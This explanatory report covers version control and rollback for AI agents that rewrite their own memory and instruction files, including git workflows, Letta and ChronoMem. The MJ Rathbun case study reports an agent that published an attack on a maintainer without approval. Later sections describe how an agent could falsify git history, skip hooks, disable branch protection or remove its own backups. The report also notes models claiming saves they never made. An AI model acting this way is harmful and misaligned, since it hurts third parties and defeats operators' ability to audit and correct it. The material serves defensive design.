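# Version control, snapshots and rollback for AI agents that edit their own memory and instructions

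## What an agent can rewrite about itself and how a change is reversed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message, and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. The model itself only takes in text and produces more text. The scaffold, which some papers call the harness, is the rest of the agent: the instructions, the tools, the memory, and the control code that feeds text to the model and carries out the actions it chooses. Many agents can edit parts of their own scaffold, and a lasting change of this kind is a self-edit. Version control means keeping every earlier state of a set of files so that people can see what changed and restore an earlier state. If an agent makes a bad self-edit that didn't need approval, a person can use version control to undo it.

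### What lasts from one session to the next

A language model starts each session (a continuous stretch of conversation or work) with nothing from the last one except the text that the scaffold puts in its prompt. Much of an agent's character is therefore stored in ordinary files. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, Bau Lab's guide to the agents it runs, describes the scaffold as a set of text files and conventions that give a model its identity, memory and capabilities.

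OpenClaw is open-source agent software that people run on their own machines, and its *Agent workspace* lists the files in an agent's workspace. The software loads the instruction files AGENTS.md and SOUL.md at the start of every session. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, and SOUL.md holds persona, tone and boundaries. The memory store consists of dated daily logs and MEMORY.md, a shorter file of long-term facts and decisions that is meant only for the user's private main session. A separate folder holds skills, which are written procedures for particular kinds of task.

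Who writes these files varies by product. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people write the instruction file CLAUDE.md, and the model writes a second set of notes from the corrections it receives. In Nous Research's Hermes Agent, the user writes SOUL.md, while the agent maintains MEMORY.md and a profile of the user, according to the company's *Which File Does What?*. In OpenClaw, the template for SOUL.md tells the agent that the file is "yours to evolve". Editing any of these files changes what the model is likely to do but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic describes both kinds of Claude Code file as context rather than enforced configuration, and recommends a separate program hook for any action that must never happen.

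*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on persistent agents, defines an always-on agent as one whose behaviour depends on state from before the current task. The definition includes an agent that wakes once a day and reads yesterday's notes, but not one that runs continuously and wipes everything between requests.

An agent that fine-tunes itself also changes its model's weights, the numbers learned in training. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) arranges the changeable parts of an agent in five layers and scores each from 0 to 1 on how often it changes (μ), how easily people can observe it (o), how reversible it is (r) and how strongly it affects the rest (c). The paper combines these scores into a "governance load", g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05), which is higher for layers that change often, strongly affect the rest, and are hard to observe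 or reverse.

| Layer | μ | c | r | o | Load g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training for safe behaviour | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description, such as SOUL.md | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Changes to weights while in use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Tallam's scores are illustrative, not measured, and the stack has no layer for tools or control code, which some agents can also rewrite. Still, the formula gives a simple argument for version control. The self-description changes most often but has the smallest load, because anyone can read and restore it. If memory were equally reversible, scoring 0.95 instead of 0.35, its load would fall from 0.61 to about 0.05. This calculation assumes that restoring the earlier text also removes the influence of the text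 it replaces, which is far from obvious.

### One self-edit, followed to its effect

Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* describes how Hermes Agent edits its own memory. Suppose a user tells the agent to stop putting "sudo", the command for administrator rights, in front of its Docker commands, because the user's account already has access. The model calls the memory tool with a line to add to MEMORY.md. The tool scans the line for signs of prompt injection (planted text meant to hijack a model) or attempts to steal credentials. It also checks that the line isn't an exact duplicate and that the file will stay within 2,200 characters, then immediately writes the line to disk.

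The agent's standing prompt has not changed yet. Hermes copies the memory files into the prompt when a session starts and keeps that copy frozen until the session ends, which avoids processing a new prompt. Until then, the correction works only because it appears in the conversation. The next session loads the new line, so when someone asks for a container to be restarted, the model reads the line along with the request and leaves out "sudo". This is the first action the edit itself has caused, and the conversation that would explain it has already ended.

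The delay can last for weeks, because on messaging platforms Hermes treats a chat as a single session that survives restarts of the machine. A person who restores an old SOUL.md in the middle of a session also has to start a new session before the restored text takes effect.

Self-edits are also hard to follow from the chat alone. After a turn, a background review may save a memory that nobody asked for. The user sees a short notice by default, but the review can still save memories when notices are off. Small models in particular often report saving something without having called the tool, and Nous Research advises users to check the file.

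### Commits, snapshots and checkpoints

Git, the version control program that most programmers use, stores the history of a folder as a chain of commits. A commit is a recorded change, with its time, its author and its difference from the version before. Take an instruction file of three lines:

```
Ask before sending email.
Answer in plain English.
Keep notes in the memory folder.
```

On Monday the agent rewrites the first line and commits the change. Git can display the difference, or diff, with a minus sign for the old text and a plus sign for the new:

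```
- Ask before sending email.
+ Send routine email without asking.
```

On Tuesday the user improves the third line so that the agent keeps one file of notes per day, and she commits that change too. On Friday she discovers that the agent has been writing to her clients.

She can undo Monday's edit in two ways. A revert applies Monday's diff in reverse and records the result as a new commit. This restores the first line, keeps Tuesday's improvement, and leaves both the mistake and its repair in the history. She can also restore a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the whole state at one moment. Sunday's snapshot would bring back all three lines as they were, removing Tuesday's improvement along with the bad edit. Both methods are forms of rollback, which means putting an earlier saved state back into use. The revert loses less, but she has to know which commit did the damage. If she suspects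 that something went wrong during the week but can't tell what, the snapshot is safer.

Git can restore only what someone has committed. OpenClaw recommends a private git repository so that the workspace is "backed up and recoverable", but leaves the timing of commits to the user's instructions and habits. If the agent changes a line twice between commits, git can't restore the version after the first change. OpenClaw also keeps session transcripts and credentials outside the workspace, so restoring the repository doesn't change them.

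A checkpoint is a snapshot taken during a task so that the task can resume or rewind from there. It has to cover more than text files. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system for long tasks that restores both the environment and the agent's context, which is the text the model is working from. Restoring only the environment would leave the model acting on files that no longer exist. After a rewind, the system still gives the agent information from earlier attempts so that it can try a different approach. This is useful after an ordinary failure, but it could also bring back a malicious instruction that an earlier attempt had picked up.

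### Approval before a change, reversal after it

The older safeguard is prior approval, in which a person or a program must approve a change before it takes effect. Hermes Agent offers this as a setting, off by default. When it is on, the agent asks the user immediately if they are at the command line; elsewhere, it queues each memory write until the user accepts or rejects it. Hermes refuses a queued edit if the entry it targets has changed since the edit was queued, so that nobody approves a change to text they have not seen.

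Approval delays every change, including good ones. Nous Research's troubleshooting advice lists a write still waiting in the queue as one reason an agent may seem to have "forgotten" something. Approval also depends on the reviewer's judgment, because the reviewer sees a line of text and has to guess how it will affect the agent in situations that have not come up yet. Tallam expects the typical failure of self-modifying agents to be gradual drift, in which small updates that are each reasonable add up to behaviour nobody authorised. A reviewer who judges one update at a time could approve them all. There is also little research on such checks. Ding and colleagues found that 87 of the 435 works they examined touched on validating a record before use, most of them only by filtering what the agent retrieves later.

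Relying on reversal means nobody has to wait for approval, which suits an agent that makes many small edits, and people can judge a change by its results instead of its wording. The drawback is that a bad change stays in effect until someone notices it, which took from Monday to Friday in the email example. OpenClaw's template for SOUL.md shortens this delay a little by telling the agent to inform the user whenever it changes the file, but the user doesn't approve the change and only hears of it if the agent follows the template. Tallam argues that the delay is a risk because an altered self-description influences what the agent stores in memory, and reverting the description later leaves those memories in place. By that argument, people should decide how often to review based on the deepest layer that is changing, even though the instruction file is the easiest to inspect.

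Reversing a change also requires a copy of the earlier text. Hermes once had a memory action that replaced a whole entry. Models used it to change a single phrase and deleted the other facts in the entry. Nous Research replaced the action with one that changes only the selected words. This prevents the accident from recurring, but it doesn't recover the lost facts for users who had no other copy.

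Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown. An agent that can write to its own saved versions may also be able to erase them, so rollback then depends on the agent's corrigibility.

### Three kinds of rollback

The word "rollback" covers operations of very different difficulty, and Ding and colleagues distinguish three. Internal-state rollback reverts something the agent has stored, such as a fact in memory. Workflow rollback handles a multi-step task that has stopped partway. For example, an agent that has booked a flight but cannot find a hotel cancels the flight. Engineers call this compensation, because cancelling is a new action that makes up for the earlier one. External-effect rollback tries to undo a result that is already final outside the agent's saved state, such as a payment or a deleted record, but this is sometimes impossible.

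*Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a similar distinction more formally. It splits an agent's state into an epistemic part (its context and accumulated information) and a world part (the changes its actions have caused). The epistemic part can always be reversed by cutting the context off at an earlier point. Whether the world part can be reversed depends on the action. Reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. Other actions have no exact inverse, but a compensating action can leave the world in an acceptable state. The claim that the epistemic part can always be reversed fits a single run better than an agent with a memory store, because cutting the context does not delete a note the agent has already written to disk.

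Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 27, or about 6%, provide some kind of rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. None reports how often recovery succeeds after stored state has gone bad, or what resources it requires. The figure of 27 is uncertain. When a second person independently classified a sample of the works, the two coders agreed on 11 of the 19 that either had marked as involving rollback. The survey doesn't cover the whole field, but its searches included rollback and related topics, so the low number isn't simply due to a failure to look for such work. The count also combines all three kinds of rollback, so the number of works that can undo an external effect must be smaller still.

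Whether a rollback has corrected an agent comes down to four questions, which the email example can illustrate.

1. Does an intact earlier copy exist? Git held Sunday's version because someone had committed it. In Hermes Agent the answer depends on the item: the command that deletes a learned skill moves it to an archive, while the same command removes a memory entry outright.
2. Who can alter that copy? If the agent can rewrite the repository as freely as the instruction file, a clean history proves little.
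3. Does the old behaviour return along with the old text? During the week the agent may have noted in its memory store that the client likes quick replies, and that note survives a revert of the first line.
4. What has already left the agent? The emails are in other people's inboxes, and some of the recipients may have acted on them.

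## Instruction files under git: OpenClaw and the MJ Rathbun agent

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The agent's operator, who has stayed anonymous, later released its SOUL.md but could not say when some of its most combative lines were added or which model added them. A git history of the file could have shown the date and perhaps the model, but he has not published one, and it isn't known whether he kept one.

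### The rejected code and the attack

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He gives the background in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts on his blog, The Shamblog. Poor contributions written with AI had been taking up the maintainers' time, so they required that a human who understands the change stand behind any new code. An account called crabby-rathbun then opened a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the project's code on GitHub, for an issue the maintainers had labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the pull request, a step he describes as routine.

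*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the website the agent maintained, is the agent's account of the next two hours. The agent looked up Shambaugh's earlier contributions and found that he did similar performance work. It then wrote a post accusing him of hypocrisy, because the project had accepted his 25% speed-up and rejected the agent's 36% one. It committed the post with git, pushed it to the public site, and linked to it in a comment on the closed pull request. The agent's list of completed steps includes "Made it a permanent public record".

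In *Forensics and More Fallout*, his third post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh charted the account's activity on GitHub. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack came 8 hours in. The agent also posted an apology in that time, but the attack stayed online. Shambaugh later told the Casualty Actuarial Society that someone could have been steering the agent for part of that time, but clearly not for all of it.

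### What the operator said and what he assumed

The operator came forward about six days after the attack, and Shambaugh quotes him at length in the fourth post on The Shamblog. By his account, he ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, switched between models from several providers, and told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software. He mostly sent replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". He says he didn't order the attack or read it before the agent posted it. When the agent reported the angry reaction, he says, he told it only that it "should act more professional".

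Outsiders can't check these claims, because the public record covers only what the agent did on GitHub and its website. The SOUL.md that the operator released matches one the agent had posted, except that the agent's copy lacks several final lines. But the operator could also publish on that website, so the match is weak confirmation.

The agent's operator offers only a guess about where the wording came from. In a passage of his statement quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, he singles out the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" and says he can't tell which "model iteration" introduced or modified some of the lines. He had connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, early on, and he assumes that some drift in its files happened there.

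The guess is plausible. A post on Moltbook enters the context of every bot that reads and responds to it (Fortune, 2026). That influence normally ends with the session, so the agent would have had to write a line into SOUL.md for it to last. Nobody has published evidence of such a write, and the agent's own account doesn't settle the question. In a late post about its configuration, it wrote of SOUL.md, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

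Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. In the 75% case, he thinks it most likely that the operator wrote some of the combative lines in the file and the agent added others. The evidence for who wrote them is mainly stylistic. "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" contain the sort of mistakes that people make, while many other lines read like a model's prose. In the copy on Shambaugh's blog, the "Don't stand down" line has curly apostrophes, as does the operator's own statement, while the rest of the file and the agent's posts have straight ones. This suggests that the operator pasted the line in, but it is weak evidence because some models also produce curly apostrophes.

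The only earlier text available to compare with Rathbun's file is OpenClaw's public template. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the template includes the line "You are becoming someone". Rathbun's file had "You're important" instead. Comparing the two shows the total change, but not the order of the edits, when they were made or who made them. This is why Shambaugh wrote, before the operator had come forward, that "we need to see the history of its SOUL.md document".

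### OpenClaw's workspace as a repository

According to its current documentation, OpenClaw automatically makes every new workspace a git repository if git is installed, though the defaults may have been different in February. The repository saves nothing until the user or the agent makes a commit.

The repository can cover more than SOUL.md. USER.md, which holds current directives about the user's preferences, loads in every session along with SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. IDENTITY.md holds the agent's name and manner, and BOOT.md can hold a checklist that runs when OpenClaw starts. A rule such as "Don't stand down" could affect the agent from several of these files, so a history of the whole folder is safer than copies of one file.

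Besides the transcripts and credentials, the repository excludes the configuration file, the managed skills, which OpenClaw stores apart from the workspace's own skills, and the record of how the agent's requests were routed to models. The missing routing record matters for the question that Rathbun's operator couldn't answer. A commit would show when a line was added, but it would identify the model only if the commit message named it. Otherwise, he would have to match the time against the session records. OpenClaw has separate backup tools for the state kept outside the repository, and the notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* list "full backups" among that release's additions.

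The documentation recommends that users add every changed file after the first commit and commit them all with the message "Update memory". An edit to SOUL.md would then be in the same commit as a day's ordinary notes, under a message that doesn't mention it. Committing instruction files separately makes a bad edit easier to find and lets a person undo it without also undoing the notes.

### Finding one line among five commits

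Suppose that an operator does commit SOUL.md separately, and that the file has gone through five versions in March. The history here is invented, except that the bad line comes from Rathbun's file. The operator first asks for the log, which lists the commits that changed the file, newest first:

```
git log --format="%h %as %an: %s" -- SOUL.md

e5a71c0 2026-03-09 agent: Test before pull requests
d48b2f6 2026-03-07 operator: Allow one-sentence answers
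c3907ad 2026-03-05 agent: Refine tone
b26e4d1 2026-03-03 agent: Read docs first
a10f5c8 2026-03-01 operator: First version
```

Each line gives the commit's short identifier, its date, its author and the message that the author wrote. "Refine tone" sounds harmless, and an operator who reads only the messages would pass over it. The diff is more informative, because git computes it from the text itself:

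```
git diff b26e4d1 c3907ad -- SOUL.md

  Have opinions and give reasons.
- Accept a maintainer's decision.
+ Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!
```

If the operator already knows which line is bad, there is a shorter way. The blame command prints the current file and puts beside each line the commit that last changed it (the output here is slightly simplified):

```
git blame SOUL.md

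a10f5c8 operator 03-01  You fix bugs in scientific software.
e5a71c0 agent    03-09  Run the tests before a pull request.
d48b2f6 operator 03-07  Use one sentence when one is enough.
b26e4d1 agent    03-03  Read the docs before asking.
a10f5c8 operator 03-01  Have opinions and give reasons.
c3907ad agent    03-05  Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!
```

This is the attribution that Shambaugh tried to reconstruct from spelling mistakes. But if somebody had later corrected a comma in the last line, blame would show that correction instead of the commit of 5 March. Blame also doesn't show deleted lines, so if the agent had deleted "Accept a maintainer's decision", nothing in the current file would look wrong. Running `git log -S"Accept a maintainer" -- SOUL.md` would find the deletion, because it lists the commits that added or removed those words.

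When an operator knows only that the agent has begun to behave badly, they can use `git bisect` to find the version where the behaviour started. The operator picks a version they trust and a later one that misbehaves, then runs the agent on a test case with a version halfway between them. The result shows which half contains the change, and the operator repeats the test on that half. If the first version is good and the fifth is bad, two rounds are enough. Each round needs several runs, because a model doesn't respond the same way every time.

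Bisecting also works best when a single edit caused the behaviour. Shambaugh's explanation of the attack combines several lines of Rathbun's SOUL.md, including those about strong opinions, calling things out, free speech and being a "God". If the behaviour needs all of them, bisecting finds only the last one added and leaves the others in the file.

### Reverting one commit or resetting to an earlier one

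Once the operator has found commit c3907ad, he can revert it or restore the whole file as it stood on 3 March, with the same trade-off as in the email example. Either way, a new commit records what he did.

A hard reset to b26e4d1 is more drastic because it moves the current branch (the line of commits git is following) back to 3 March and returns every tracked file to its state at that commit. In an OpenClaw workspace, these files can include the agent's daily notes, so the agent loses what it has learned since then along with the bad instruction. The last three commits also disappear from the branch's log. Git usually keeps them on the same machine for some weeks, but an investigator who looked only at the log would see no sign that the file had ever contained the bad line.

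| Operation | Later good edits to SOUL.md | Other tracked files | Log afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git revert c3907ad` | Kept | Unchanged, if the commit touched only SOUL.md | Six commits |
| `git restore --source=b26e4d1 SOUL.md`, then commit | Lost | Unchanged | Six commits |
| `git reset --hard b26e4d1` | Lost | Back to 3 March | Two commits |

If an agent has harmed someone, either of the first two is better, because both keep the record of how the file changed, which is evidence. A reset makes sense when the operator distrusts everything since a certain date, including the notes, and has first saved the discarded commits under another name. Later experiments test whether the agent goes back to its earlier behavior once a new session has loaded the restored text.

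### What a history would have given the operator

With regular commits, Rathbun's operator could have found which two commits the line "Don't stand down" was added between, and used that to test his guess about Moltbook. The guess is wrong if the line was already in the file before he connected the agent to Moltbook. If the line appeared soon afterwards, that would support the guess, and the transcript of that session could show what the agent had been reading when it made the edit.

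The missing history would also have let him reverse the edit within minutes, but only if he had checked it. He had set up the agent so that he could follow it through its blog, and he left it running for six days after the attack. By his own account, he responded to the backlash with a single chat message about professionalism.

No change to SOUL.md could have recalled the post, either. The attack was on a public website and linked from the pull request before Shambaugh could respond. According to The Decoder, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of online commenters took the agent's side. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then retracted an article about the affair because its reporter had used AI that made up quotations from Shambaugh. Deleting the agent's post would not have reversed any of this, and Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online as a public record.

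Requiring approval before publication could have stopped the post, but the operator had told the agent to respond without asking him. A version history would have helped him prevent a second attack, but not the first.

### Keeping the history out of the agent's reach

All of this assumes that the history is genuine. An agent that can run commands on the machine that stores its repository can usually rewrite the history too. It can amend the latest commit, rebuild the branch without a particular commit, or delete the hidden folder where git stores the history. Rathbun's account of the attack shows that it ran git commands itself, including commit and push. There is no public evidence that it tampered with any history, but nothing known about its setup would have prevented it.

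Git offers partial protection against a falsified history. It computes each commit's identifier from the saved files, the author, the date, the message and the previous commit's identifier. If the agent altered the commit of 5 March, that commit and all later ones would get new identifiers, but only someone who had kept the old identifiers elsewhere could detect the change this way. The author's name is even less reliable, because git accepts whatever name is configured on the machine. If an agent shares its operator's settings, the log and `git blame` will attribute its edits to the operator.

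The operator therefore needs a copy that the agent can add commits to but can't overwrite. OpenClaw recommends pushing the workspace to a private remote, a copy of the repository on a service such as GitHub. By default, anyone who can push to a remote can often also force-push, which overwrites the remote's history with the local one. Hosting services let the owner protect a branch so that the server refuses force-pushes and deletions. The agent can still add new versions, including bad ones, but the earlier versions stay.

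The protection fails if the agent can switch it off. OpenClaw's instructions have the user log in to GitHub and set up the remote on the same machine that runs the agent's software. If the user logs in as the repository's owner, an agent with access to that login may be able to remove the protection and then force the push. Giving the agent a separate account that can push but not change settings prevents this. It also makes authorship more reliable, because the service can record which account pushed each commit, regardless of the author name in the commit.

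A protected remote still holds only the versions that reach it. An agent could change SOUL.md, act on the new text and restore the old wording before the next commit, and the log would not record the change. The commits should therefore come from a program that the agent doesn't control, such as one that saves the instruction files whenever a session loads them and notes the commit's identifier in the session record. An investigator could then match each action to the text in force at the time. Rathbun's operator told the agent to create scheduled reminders for almost everything and to manage them itself. A backup set up in the same way would have run only as long as the agent left it in place.

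## Memory stores that keep every version: Letta and ChronoMem

Unlike SOUL.md, which is one short file that a person can read in full, a memory store can hold hundreds of entries, and the agent writes many of them from other entries. For example, a remark in a conversation becomes a fact about the user, which then shapes a summary. Undoing one bad entry can therefore leave others that repeat it. Letta, a company whose software runs agents with long-term memory, and ChronoMem, a research system, both save versions of the whole store. They differ in when they save a version and what a person must know to restore one.

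### How Letta's files reach the prompt

In February 2026 Letta announced Context Repositories, which hold the memory of its coding agent, Letta Code, as a folder of Markdown text files under git. Each file starts with a header that describes its contents:

```
---
description: "How Maya likes her travel booked"
---
Book trains, not flights, for trips under five hours.
```

The location of a file determines how much of it goes into the prompt. The June 2026 edition of Letta's *MemFS* describes a layout in which the prompt includes the full text of every file in the `system/` folder on every turn. For all other files, the prompt includes only the path and description, and the agent opens a file when it looks relevant. A later edition of *MemFS* replaces `system/` with the top folder of the repository and gives each subfolder an index file. According to Letta's *Changelog*, new cloud agents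 have used this later layout since version 0.32.18.

The agent can move files in and out of the part of memory that always loads into the prompt, so it can weaken a rule without editing it. Git records these moves as well as text edits, and restoring the earlier commit puts the file back both on disk and in the prompt. Because the software loads these files on every turn, the restored text should take effect without the new session that Hermes Agent needs.

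### From an edit to a commit

The agent edits a memory file with ordinary file tools, or uses a script to change many files at once. The change exists only in the working copy on that machine until the agent commits it with a message. A cloud agent also pushes the commit to a repository that Letta hosts, so the same agent can fetch it from any other computer. An agent that runs only locally commits to a repository on the user's machine, which the user is responsible for backing up.

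Letta's version history depends partly on the agent committing its changes, although Letta describes every change as "automatically versioned". If the agent leaves changes uncommitted, the software only reminds it from time to time, so the history can have the same gaps as in an OpenClaw workspace.

Letta addresses some of the weaknesses of a plain git folder. According to the instructions it gives its agents, reproduced in Agent Skills' *Git-Backed Memory Repos*, the software sets the agent's name as the author of its commits, so the log doesn't attribute them to the operator. A user can also mark a file as read-only. A hook, a small program that git runs before it accepts a commit, then rejects any commit in which the agent changes the file or removes the mark. An agent with a command line can tell git to skip local hooks, so the mark is reliable only if the server checks it too. According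 to the instructions, the hook exists to catch commits that Letta's server would reject, but an agent that runs only locally has no such server.

The software can also copy each commit to a second repository, such as a private one on GitHub. It copies in the background and lets the agent continue if a copy fails, so the user has to check the transfer log to know whether the backup is complete.

### Several subagents, one memory

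Git also lets Letta divide the work of learning from old conversations. If Maya has 300 past coding sessions, the main agent can start three subagents, which are extra agents for a single task, and give each 100 sessions to read. Each subagent writes in its own worktree, a separate working folder with its own branch of the repository, and then merges its changes into the main memory. A background process that Letta calls dreaming works the same way. According to Letta's *Memory*, dreaming starts after a set number of user messages, or when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. A subagent then reviews recent conversations and writes useful lessons into memory.

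When two subagents change different files, git merges their work automatically. If both change the same line, git stops and puts both versions in the file, and someone, usually the agent, has to choose. Since version 0.33.0, a background worker can also repair conflicts after a turn.

Git compares text without interpreting its meaning, so a merge can introduce contradictions into the memory. For example, one subagent could write "Maya uses npm" in a file about tools while another writes "Maya uses pnpm" in a file about projects. Git would merge both changes without a warning.

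Letta has a clean-up routine for disorganised memories. A subagent splits large files, merges duplicates and arranges everything in 15 to 25 files. This makes the memory easier to use, but a bad line from before the clean-up may now be in a different file with different wording, so git can't simply reverse the commit that added it. The routine saves a backup first. A restore command replaces the entire current memory with a backup, and the user has to confirm this with the `--force` option. For smaller repairs, people use ordinary git commands.

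### How ChronoMem saves and restores

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, took the timing of versions away from the agent. Their system is an add-on for the Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google's open-source framework for building agents. It intercepts every write to long-term memory and saves a new version each time. If a user says "I moved to New York", ChronoMem does the following:

1. It appends the statement to a permanent log of events, with a sequence number and the time.
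2. It makes a snapshot of the whole memory as it stands after that event, and a short description of what changed.
3. It saves the snapshot and the description under a new version number.
4. It moves HEAD, the pointer to the active version, to that number.

All of this happens in one database transaction, so if any step fails, the memory stays as it was. Loading a snapshot is faster than rebuilding an old state by replaying the log, but keeping snapshots takes more storage than keeping only the log. If 1,000 writes each add one entry and remove nothing, the snapshots together hold 500,500 copies of entries, although the current memory has only 1,000. Letta's design avoids most of this duplication because Git stores an unchanged file only once.

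Every read returns only the version at HEAD. After a rollback to version 12, a search must behave as if versions 13 and later had never existed. This is much stricter than telling a model to disregard what it learned later, because the memory no longer supplies the later text.

To roll back, ChronoMem loads the chosen snapshot, replaces the current memory with it, moves HEAD and deletes all later versions. If the agent also searches its memory through an external index, ChronoMem updates the index afterwards but doesn't guarantee that the update succeeds. An index that missed the update could keep returning entries that the rollback removed.

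Deleting the later versions makes a mistaken rollback harder to reverse than a hard reset in git, which leaves the discarded commits recoverable for a while. ChronoMem keeps its event log separate from its versions, so an engineer might be able to rebuild the deleted versions by replaying the log, but Su and colleagues don't describe a procedure for this.

### Finding the version a user means

Users are more likely to say something like "forget what I said after the move" than to give a version number, so ChronoMem has to work out which version they mean. It searches the short descriptions of the versions instead of the snapshots, so the search doesn't slow down as the snapshots grow. Each description lists the facts that the write added, changed or removed, along with a summary, the type of change, and labels for the session and time.

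ChronoMem runs two searches at once. One ranks descriptions by the words they share with the request. The other compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and could match "the move" to "relocated to New York". The system then combines the two rankings with a standard formula:

```
score = 1 / (60 + rank by words) + 1 / (60 + rank by meaning)
```

A version that ranks first in the word search and eighth in the meaning search scores 1/61 + 1/68, or about 0.0311. One that ranks third in both scores higher, at 2/63, or about 0.0317. The formula thus favours versions that both searches rank fairly high. A reranker, a model that reads the request together with each leading candidate, then reorders these candidates, and ChronoMem restores the top one.

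Choosing the right version is harder than an ordinary search because the descriptions record changes, while the user is asking for a state. "Undo the move" most closely matches the version that recorded the move, but the user wants the version before it. "Forget what I said after the move" also closely matches the version that recorded the move, and that may well be the right one.

### Answering as if later events had not happened

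Su and colleagues tested the system on two existing collections. LoCoMo contains very long conversations spread over many sessions, with questions about them and summaries of events. MemoryAgentBench gives an agent information in small steps, including updates that replace earlier facts. Neither collection involved rollback, so the researchers added it. The agent takes in the whole conversation, is asked to return to an earlier point, and must then answer questions or summarise events as if nothing later had happened. For example, if a user moved from Boston to New York in the ninth session and the agent is asked to return to the fifth, the correct home city is Boston.

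The researchers built the requests from templates such as "go back to when {anchor} was true", filled in a fact from the data, and had a language model rephrase them. They excluded version numbers, dates and session numbers, and threw out any request that could refer to more than one point. Real users would often give a date, which would help, but many of their requests would be less precise than these.

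The first result is how often each search method found the right version.

| Method | LoCoMo: exact version | LoCoMo: within two versions | MemoryAgentBench: exact version | MemoryAgentBench: within two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 9.3% | 13.1% | 14.1% | 23.3% |
| Meaning only | 8.7% | 12.8% | 12.7% | 24.9% |
| Both combined | 12.0% | 17.9% | 24.3% | 40.5% |
| ChronoMem, with reranker | 20.5% | 31.2% | 33.4% | 58.0% |

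The reranker clearly helps, but on LoCoMo the system still chooses the wrong version about four times out of five. On MemoryAgentBench it chooses the right one 33.4% of the time according to the paper's table, but 39.4% according to its text. Either figure is too low for a command that deletes everything after the version it picks. Restoring a version that is too early destroys good memories, and restoring one that is too late keeps what the user wanted to remove. A cautious product would show the user a few candidates before restoring anything, but the right version was among the top five only 38.9% of the time on LoCoMo and 60.2% on MemoryAgentBench, according to the tables.

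The researchers then compared ChronoMem with three ways of imitating a rollback. In the first, they gave the model the rollback request and the question but left the memory as it was. In the second, they put the entire history in the prompt and told the model to answer as if it were at the earlier point. The third retrieved relevant pieces of the history without restoring any version. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, one of three models they used:

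| Method | LoCoMo questions (F1) | MemoryAgentBench questions (accuracy) | LoCoMo summaries (ROUGE-1) | MemoryAgentBench summaries (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 2.3% | 0.8% | 0.10 | 2% |
| Full history in the prompt | 19.3% | 21.3% | 0.17 | 8% |
| Retrieval only | 28.9% | 35.5% | 0.21 | 3% |
| ChronoMem | 36.1% | 53.8% | 0.25 | 13% |

F1 here measures how closely an answer matches the reference answer, and ROUGE-1 counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. ChronoMem also came first on every task with the other two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. In question answering, its lead over retrieval ranged from 7 to 12 points on LoCoMo and from 14 to 21 on MemoryAgentBench.

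Restoring a version therefore works better than asking one of these models to pretend it doesn't know later information. But the scores are weaker evidence that the later information is gone. On MemoryAgentBench, ChronoMem answered 53.8% of questions correctly but picked the exact version only a third of the time. The questions come from one category of the benchmark, so the two figures may not be perfectly comparable, but a good share of the correct answers must have come from the wrong version. This can happen because most facts don't change between one version and the next. The researchers planned to record answers that relied on later facts, where this applied, but their results give no rate for it. They also didn't report a run in which the agent was given the correct version number, which would have separated search errors from model errors.

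All three models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and much weaker than the models people now use for agents. Su and colleagues conclude that consistent behaviour after a rollback depends on restoring the state and doesn't reliably come from instructions. That may well hold for stronger models too, but these experiments don't test it, and stronger models could be better at ignoring later information.

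### One entry or the whole memory

Google takes a narrower approach in Memory Bank, a service that stores memories for agents and was previously part of Vertex AI Agent Engine. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, the service keeps a separate history for each memory. Whenever it creates, changes or deletes a memory, it saves a revision that nobody can edit. If the change came from a conversation, the revision also includes what the service extracted from that conversation before merging it with the existing text. To roll back, a developer names one memory and one of its revisions. Anthropic's hosted agents have a similar design, described in *Using agent memory*, in which every change to a memory creates a permanent version of it.

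Google's rollback is closer to restoring one file from an old commit than to `git revert`, because it also drops every later edit to that memory. The launch post, *Vertex AI Agent Engine introduced Memory Revisions!*, compares it to `git revert`.

An invented example shows the drawbacks of each approach. On 1 June, Maya's agent has two entries about where she lives: a fact, "Maya lives in Boston", and a summary, "Maya is in Boston; schedule her calls in Eastern Time". On 2 June she mentions that her sister is moving to Denver. The agent misunderstands and changes the fact to "Maya lives in Denver". That night a background job rewrites the summary to match, changing Eastern Time to Mountain Time. Over the next week the agent correctly records that Maya is allergic to penicillin and has a new accountant. On 9 June she notices that her calls are two hours off.

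| Entry | 9 June, before any repair | After rolling back the fact alone | After restoring the whole store to 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Denver | Boston | Boston |
| Summary | Denver, Mountain Time | Denver, Mountain Time | Boston, Eastern Time |
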